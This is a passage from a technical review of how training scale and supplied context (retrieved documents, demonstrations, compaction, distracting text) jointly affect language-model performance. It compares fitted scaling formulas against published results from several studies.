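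*You don't need long context* (2026) gives some practical evidence of this. It studies software agents, whose context fills up with commands and results as they work through a task in many steps. The researchers gave the agents a smaller context limit and had them compact the text (replace it with a shorter version) whenever they neared that limit. In a test with 300 programming tasks, GPT 5.6 Sol gained 4.4 points of accuracy under its best setting, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, compaction raised Claude Opus 4.5's score at every setting, with the largest gain, 5.6 points, at a limit of 32k tokens.

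These are the largest gains from several settings, so a typical gain is probably smaller. Compaction also changes the prompt's content as well as its length, and OpenAI points out that it can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. Even so, the product formula allows no gain from shortening a prompt that already fits within the context limit.

### The condition that context stays relevant

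Montgomery and colleagues limit their formula to context that stays relevant as it grows. This condition excludes the filler experiments, so lower scores on prompts padded with Shakespeare or blank space do not contradict the formula as stated. It also excludes much of the ordinary use of long prompts, including long conversations, agents' logs, large collections of search results, and whole books with a question about one page.

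Relevance is also a matter of degree. The 500th search result may be on the right topic without helping to answer the question, and a 500th demonstration may repeat what the first ten showed. Without a separate measure of relevance, one can always explain a falling score by saying that the added text wasn't relevant enough.

A more general formula would treat relevant context and total length as two inputs:

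P = f(C) × g(r) × h(n)

Here r is the amount of relevant context, n is the total number of tokens in the prompt, and h starts near 1 and falls as n grows. The limit penalty would still apply. In Montgomery and colleagues' prompts, r and n grew together, so their scores can determine only the product of g and h.

Separating the two would require prompts in which r and n vary independently. For arithmetic, researchers could take a prompt with 7 demonstrations, about 600 tokens, and pad it with unrelated prose to the length of a prompt with 63 demonstrations, about 4,900 tokens. The effect of the padding measures h, and the difference in score between the padded prompt and the one with 63 demonstrations measures the value of the extra demonstrations. Researchers should also vary the position of the padding, because distance from the question matters.

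The falling term would need at least two constants for each task. Fitting h(n) = exp(−c·n^δ), where n now counts only the filler, to the masked-filler scores of Llama-3.1-8B at 3,750 and 30,000 tokens gives δ = 0.35 for MMLU and 1.23 for GSM8K. On MMLU most of the loss comes early, while on GSM8K the score falls slowly at first and then faster. At the lengths in between, the fitted curves are within 2 points of the measured scores for MMLU but off by almost 5 for GSM8K. Since h approaches 0 for very long prompts, it would also need a floor on multiple-choice tasks, where guessing earns some points.

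The constants would depend on the model as well. The same amount of blank space lowered GPT-4o's score far less than Mistral's, and GPT-6 Astra loses far less than GPT-5.6 Sol on very long retrieval tests. If better-trained models lose less as prompts get longer, then h depends on training, and a longer prompt doesn't change every model's score by the same percentage. The formula would then no longer be a simple product of a compute term and a context term.

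The relevant amount r needs a definition that does not depend on the score the formula is meant to predict. It could be the share of the needed facts that the prompt contains for tasks with retrieved documents, or the number of labels that the demonstrations cover for classification. Yue and colleagues' measure, the gain from one document or one demonstration, is easy to obtain and works for any task, but it gives a single value per task, so it cannot distinguish the 2nd document from the 500th.

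## Studies that vary training and supplied information together

Testing the bottleneck argument requires models with different amounts of training to answer the same questions with and without extra information. Several groups have run such tests, mostly with retrieved documents rather than demonstrations. Whether training makes the extra information more or less valuable depends on how strong the models are and how the researchers measure the gain.

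### A law for training and retrieval

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The models use the architecture of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. The researchers also built datastores, or searchable collections of text, with up to 20 billion tokens. For each question, a search system picked the five best-matching passages from a datastore and put them in the prompt.

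Their main measure, on nine benchmarks, is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. They predict it with

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − G(N, D, R)

The first term is the perplexity without retrieval. It has the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, A/N^α + B/D^β + L₀. The second is the gain from retrieval:

G = K·N^(−δ)·(D/(10N))^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

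N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and R is the number of tokens in the datastore, all in billions. K, δ, ζ and η are constants fitted for each benchmark. Without a datastore the logarithm is zero, so there is no gain. If δ is positive, larger models gain less from the same datastore. If ζ is positive, models with more training tokens per parameter also gain less. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, δ is 0.34 and ζ is 0.10. A model ten times larger, with the same number of tokens per parameter, therefore gets 46 percent of the gain. A model of the same size trained on ten times as many tokens per parameter gets 79 percent of the gain.

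Setting δ and ζ to zero removes N and D from the gain. The law is then additive, so a given datastore lowers every model's perplexity by the same amount. Singh and colleagues compared this version with several others. They held out either whole retrieval curves (all the results for one model size and amount of training) or all the results for one model size. The table gives the average relative errors.

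| Gain from retrieval | Held-out curves | Held-out model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.24% | 14.91% |
| Same for every model | 7.04% | 12.85% |
| Depends on model size | 6.67% | 11.36% |
| Depends on tokens per parameter | 6.98% | 12.82% |
| Depends on both | 6.29% | 10.96% |

The full interaction beat the additive law on all nine benchmarks, but by only 0.75 percentage points on average, about a third of the gain from adding a retrieval term. Two versions with more flexible forms had errors of 6.06 and 5.94 percent on held-out curves but did worse than the chosen law on held-out model sizes. Most of the chosen law's 10.96 percent error on held-out model sizes comes from the smallest model, where the error was 33 percent when the fit excluded that model's results. The error for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, was 5.3 percent.

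Both exponents are positive on every benchmark except CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, so training and retrieval are substitutes by this measure on the other seven. Part of this pattern may come from using perplexity as the unit. Suppose retrieved passages raise the probability of each character in the correct answer by 10 percent, from 0.25 to 0.275 in a weak model and from 0.50 to 0.55 in a strong one. Perplexity is one divided by that probability, so it falls by 0.36 in the weak model and by 0.18 in the strong one, although the proportional improvement is the same.

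Singh and colleagues also found more direct evidence for substitution by filling the datastore with text from the model's own training data. For models with 728 million parameters or more, this preserved 72 to 92 percent of the gain from new text. Much of what retrieval supplied was therefore information the model had already seen but could not reliably recall.

### Datastore size and prompt length

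R measures how much text the search system can choose from. The model receives five passages whether the datastore holds 1 billion tokens or 20 billion, so a larger datastore can yield better passages without lengthening the prompt. The law therefore provides little evidence about the effect of prompt length, which is the input to Montgomery and colleagues' context factor.

Context length changes only between no retrieval and any retrieval, but that change is large. Five passages of 900 tokens each total 4,500 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of 4,096, so some of the text was presumably cut. The first step in R, from no retrieval to any retrieval, therefore combines the benefit of relevant information with any harm from filling the whole context window.

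At that first step, with one datastore token per model parameter, the models typically had 91 percent of the largest gain observed. The constant η, which sets how soon a datastore starts to help, reached its upper bound on every benchmark, so the data don't determine how small a useful datastore could be.

### Likelihood and accuracy

Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to the share of wrong answers on the six multiple-choice benchmarks where accuracy varied enough to fit. Both exponents were negative on all six, meaning that larger and better-trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval, although retrieval improved their perplexity less on five of the six. On ARC-Easy, ζ was 0.10 for perplexity and −0.47 for the share of wrong answers, so with ten times as many training tokens per parameter, the perplexity gain shrinks by a fifth while the accuracy gain triples.

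An invented question with two possible answers, each one character long, shows how both can happen.

| Model and prompt | Probability of correct answer | Probability of wrong answer | Perplexity of correct answer | Correct answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no passages | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Small, with passages | 0.03 | 0.05 | 33 | 0.38 |
| Large, no passages | 0.10 | 0.12 | 10 | 0.45 |
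| Large, with passages | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6.7 | 0.60 |

The passages triple the probability that the small model gives the correct answer and cut its perplexity by 67, but they also make the wrong answer more likely, and the model still picks it. The large model's perplexity falls by only 3.3, but it switches from the wrong answer to the right one. Text on the right topic can make every answer on that topic more probable, while accuracy depends on whether the correct answer is more probable than the others.

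Singh and colleagues used an intermediate measure, the Brier loss, to find where the reversal occurs. This loss is based on the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the options. Its exponents had the same sign as those for accuracy on five of the six benchmarks, so the pattern already changes when the wrong options enter the comparison, before answers are scored as right or wrong.

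Accuracy is the relevant measure for predicting task scores. The accuracy results here support the bottleneck argument that these models need a certain amount of training to benefit from the passages, but they don't specifically support the product formula. Under a product, the accuracy gain from the passages can grow only in proportion to the score without them. That growth is limited because guessing alone gives about one quarter on ARC-Easy, and a score that starts above one third cannot triple. A product could still fit if it applied only to the part of the score above guessing.

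### Retrieval with stronger models

The models in that study are small, and the largest training run took about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of Llama-2-7B's. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models at five levels of compute, from four times that run's compute to 130 times higher still. They tested each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with and without documents from its training datasets.

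| Training compute (FLOP) | No retrieval | With retrieval | Gain | Share of errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 0.487 | 0.606 | 0.119 | 0.768 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.602 | 0.694 | 0.092 | 0.768 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 0.662 | 0.741 | 0.079 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.711 | 0.778 | 0.067 | 0.769 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 0.763 | 0.819 | 0.055 | 0.766 |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. Training and retrieval are substitutes on this test. Retrieval removed about 23 percent of errors at every level of training, so the accuracy it added fell by more than half as the models improved.

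These scores allow the same comparison of rules, which was inconclusive for the Llama-2 scores. The next table gives predictions of the strongest model's score with retrieval, based on its score without retrieval and the weakest model's scores with and without retrieval.

| Rule | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.950 |
| Sum | 0.882 |
| Sum of log-odds | 0.839 |
| Product of shortfalls | 0.818 |
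| Observed | 0.819 |

The product's prediction is off by 0.13. Subtracting the guessing level of 0.25 before multiplying makes the error larger, because the prediction then exceeds 1. Predictions from the sum and the sum of log-odds are also too high. Only the product of shortfalls is close, and its prediction is the same with or without a correction for guessing.

The near-perfect fit may be partly luck. Fang and colleagues assume a ceiling of 0.94 on MMLU because some of its questions are faulty. The share of errors that remains, measured from that ceiling, falls from 0.74 to 0.69 as the models improve. The ordinary product fails with or without this assumption.

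The bottleneck argument concerns questions that need both more training and retrieval. The observed score is 0.064 below the score predicted by adding their separate gains. If neither improvement ever turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the share of questions that either could fix alone is about 6 percentage points larger than the share that need both.

The benefit of retrieval can also be expressed as a multiple of training compute. According to Fang and colleagues' fitted curve, the weakest model would have needed 5.3 times its compute to score as well without retrieval as it did with it. This multiple rose to 7.2 at the next level and then fell to 2.9 for the strongest model. The gains on MMLU hardly changed when the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the questions, so contamination (test questions that also occur in the training data) does not explain them.

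These results can fit with the growing accuracy gains in the smaller models. A model near chance can barely use a passage, so training at first makes retrieval more valuable. Later the model knows more of the answers without help, and retrieval adds less. A sum of log-odds has this general pattern, although it overpredicted the strongest model's score here. But the two studies used different questions, training data and search systems, so the turning point remains a conjecture until someone trains one family of models across the whole range.

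### What models do with a passage

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, separated the effects of training and supplied information by first asking each model the questions without any passages, then grouping the questions by whether the model could answer them. Each model then got passages chosen so that at least one contained the answer. The three models here are from the Qwen2.5 family. The overall scores combine the published results for the two groups using each group's share of the questions.

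| Model | Unknown questions answered with passages | Known answers kept with passages | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10.0% | 43.0% | 0.090 → 0.130 |
| 3B | 12.8% | 54.4% | 0.136 → 0.185 |
| 7B | 14.6% | 58.4% | 0.185 → 0.227 |

Larger models made better use of passages on questions they could not answer alone, and they lost fewer of the answers they already knew. But because they could answer more questions alone, there were fewer questions where passages could help and more where they could hurt. Overall, the passages added 0.04 to 0.05 to every model's score. A sum using the 1.5B model's gain therefore predicts the 7B model's score with passages almost exactly (0.225), while a product predicts 0.267.

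The low scores on unknown questions understate how well 7-billion-parameter models can read. Pandey selected passages that contained the words of the answer, but a passage can mention "1972" or "Paris" without answering the question. Exact-match scoring also rejected some correct but wordy replies. Counting these would have raised the 7B model's score from 14.6 percent to about 21 percent.

Images give another example in which the errors multiply. Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters*, combined language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with images compressed into between 1 and 576 tokens. They fitted the average error on nine visual reasoning benchmarks with

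Y = (A/N^α) × (B/T^β) + D

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of image tokens and D is a constant floor (not training data). The fit predicted the error of a 14-billion-parameter model to within 2 percent. With α at 0.077 and β at 0.015, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters removes 18 percent of the error above the floor, and going from 1 to 576 image tokens removes 9 percent. Because the law multiplies errors, a larger model gains less from extra image tokens. On reading text in images, the number of tokens mattered more than the size of the model, so these exponents do not carry over to every task.

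*M4-RAG* (2025) tested models on questions about images from many cultures. Retrieved material helped smaller models, but as model size increased, the models eventually did as well or better without it.

### Demonstrations and model size

Demonstrations may have a different effect from documents, because a model sometimes needs them to infer the task. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that a model can infer almost only from the prompt. A hidden rule turns one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it. The model is given between 1 and 128 solved examples and must apply the rule to a new string. The researchers used 100 rules and wrote the bits as randomly chosen digits so that a model could not rely on familiar patterns.

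The tests covered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on 36 trillion tokens. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples. Larger models were clearly better with 16 or more examples, and the largest reached almost 35 percent accuracy with 128. Smaller models sometimes got worse between 4 and 16 examples before improving again. A similar test on Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA, found a large improvement from 1 to 7 billion parameters and almost none from 7 to 40 billion.

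The bottleneck argument fits this task well, since a model can't learn a rule from any amount of training if the rule exists only in the prompt. But training could partly replace the examples once the format was familiar. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when Breslow and colleagues wrote the bits as ordinary zeros and ones. They attribute the rise to bit-string exercises in its training data.

*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar difference between model sizes when the demonstrations come from a different subject than the question. A 27-billion-parameter model improved steadily with more demonstrations wherever such transfer helped at all. Models with 4 and 12 billion parameters often gained little or got worse, especially on GSM8K and a set of law-school admission questions. The product formula cannot represent this difference because its context factor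 has the same shape for every model.

The context length at which a model stops benefiting may depend on the model's size. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured how many associations a model can hold from its prompt and found that the number grows with model size to the power 0.82. Doubling the parameters would then raise the capacity by about 77 percent. The exponent was estimated from 11 models in four families, and its confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 1.25. If something similar holds for demonstrations, a larger model's curve would level off at a longer prompt, and the context factor in a formula would have to depend on both n and N.

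### False statements and random words

Larger models do not become better at handling every kind of context. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour a word simply because it has appeared in the prompt. They put a short text in front of a factual question such as "The capital of Germany is". The text contained a wrong answer, or distractor, in one of four settings:

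- a false statement, such as that the capital is Munich
- a true statement on a related subject, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris
- a true but irrelevant statement
- a single random word

They then measured the change in each word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the increase in the distractor's logit followed a power law in model size. The increase shrank with size for false statements (exponent −0.33) and related ones (−0.14), but grew for irrelevant statements (+0.09) and random words (+0.22). From the smallest Cerebras model to the largest, it fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements and rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. Pythia models showed the same pattern.

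A single logit is hard to interpret because raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gap between the two answers is more informative. A gap of x in the distractor's favour means that the added text multiplied the distractor's odds against the correct answer by e^x.

| Added text | Model size | Change for correct answer | Change for distractor | Effect on distractor's odds |
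|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related statement | 111M | +1.35 | +7.06 | × 300 |
| Related statement | 13B | +3.34 | +3.90 | × 1.7 |
| Random word | 111M | +0.10 | +0.82 | × 2.1 |
| Random word | 13B | −0.21 | +1.97 | × 8.8 |

When given a related statement, the small model mainly makes the word it has just read more likely, while the large model boosts the correct answer almost as much. This is consistent with the suggestion above that likelihood and accuracy diverge because better models are better at separating an answer from plausible alternatives. The situations differ, though, because here the text contains the distractor and omits the correct answer.

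Random words have the opposite effect, and larger models copy them more. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copying and the ability to filter out misleading content both strengthen with size, and that filtering works only when the text has a meaning to evaluate. They did not look inside the models to confirm that these are separate mechanisms. They also measured logits rather than accuracy. The correct answer's logit without any added text also rises with size, so a large model may still answer correctly despite its stronger tendency to copy a random word.

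The harm from irrelevant text can grow or shrink with training, depending on the text. A formula with a single term for unwanted tokens would combine false claims, which larger models resist better, with noise, which they are more likely to copy.

### Training data and the useful length of context

More training might also lengthen the context that a model can use. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, derive this from two parts of a model's loss:

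Loss = Bayes risk + approximation loss

The Bayes risk is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the last l tokens. It falls as l grows, because more text never makes an ideal predictor worse, and the measurements by Shi and colleagues roughly follow C₀ + C/l^γ, where C₀ and C are constants. The approximation loss is the distance between the trained model and that ideal predictor. They write it, apart from a constant, as A(l)/D^α(l), where D is the amount of training data. They argue that α falls as l grows, because longer texts vary in more ways and a model needs more data to learn their patterns.

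The paper uses intrinsic entropy to measure how much information about the text a model's internal representation carries. In three language models, the loss fell almost linearly as intrinsic entropy rose with longer context, which supports the paper's account of the Bayes risk.

Longer contexts help until an extra token raises the approximation loss by as much as it reduces the Bayes risk. More training data makes that increase smaller, so the optimal context is longer. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens with different context lengths. For each amount of data, one context length gave the lowest loss, and that length increased with the amount of data. Qiu's *Context Scaling* summarises the result as a bound on the optimal context length, set by the amount of training data.

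Performance need not peak at an intermediate length, because the total loss can keep falling over the whole measured range if the approximation loss rises slowly enough. The experiments with small models also used far less data than modern training runs, so their optimal lengths can't be used to estimate the limits of a current model. But the theory can also apply to a model that has already been trained. Shi and colleagues varied how much of each prompt Qwen3 models could see and found that most of the models did best at an intermediate length on three RULER tasks.

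In this account, training data and context length are complements, because a better-trained model can use more text. Uzunoglu and colleagues instead treat context and parameters as alternative places to hold the same information. They argue formally that a longer context cannot raise the minimum amount of information the parameters must hold for a given level of performance, because the predictor can always ignore the extra text.

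In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions from four fields, including law and health. Every training prompt had eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when the test prompt supported the correct answer, but worse when it had no documents or when its documents supported a wrong answer.

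The fine-tuning runs used the same number of documents but differed in how relevant those documents were. That difference changed how much the models gained from context, but training compute C hardly captures it. Two models with the same C could therefore have different context factors.

### Separate budgets

Qiu's position paper, *Context Scaling*, reports no experiments but proposes a way to organise experiments of this kind. It divides an AI system's resources into three budgets: training, the computation used for each decision, and the systems that find, select and store context. Qiu argues that to attribute an improvement to one budget, researchers should vary that budget and hold the other two fixed.

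The rule prevents a common confusion about why a search agent improved. The agent may have read better documents or reasoned about them for longer, and only a controlled comparison can separate the two. But varying one budget at a single setting of the others gives only one slope. To find out whether training and context are complements, researchers have to repeat the comparison at several levels of training, as Fang and colleagues did. Qiu also calls for estimating performance as a function of all three budgets.

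Fang and colleagues measured a small part of that surface for the other two budgets. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents, with a majority vote over several attempts at each question, and with both. On MMLU the score rose from 0.716 to 0.777 with documents, to 0.753 with voting and to 0.810 with both. A sum predicts 0.814 for the combination, a product 0.817 and a product of shortfalls 0.806. As with the Llama-2 scores, the gains are too small to show which of the three predictions is best.

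Qiu predicts that as models improve, they will gain less from help with selecting and presenting information, while access to current or private facts will remain as valuable. The shrinking gains on MMLU fit the first part of this prediction, since the retrieved documents came from the models' own training data. A fair test of the second part would give models of widely different strength facts that none of them could have learned in training, such as the current contents of a company's files, and measure how much each model gains.
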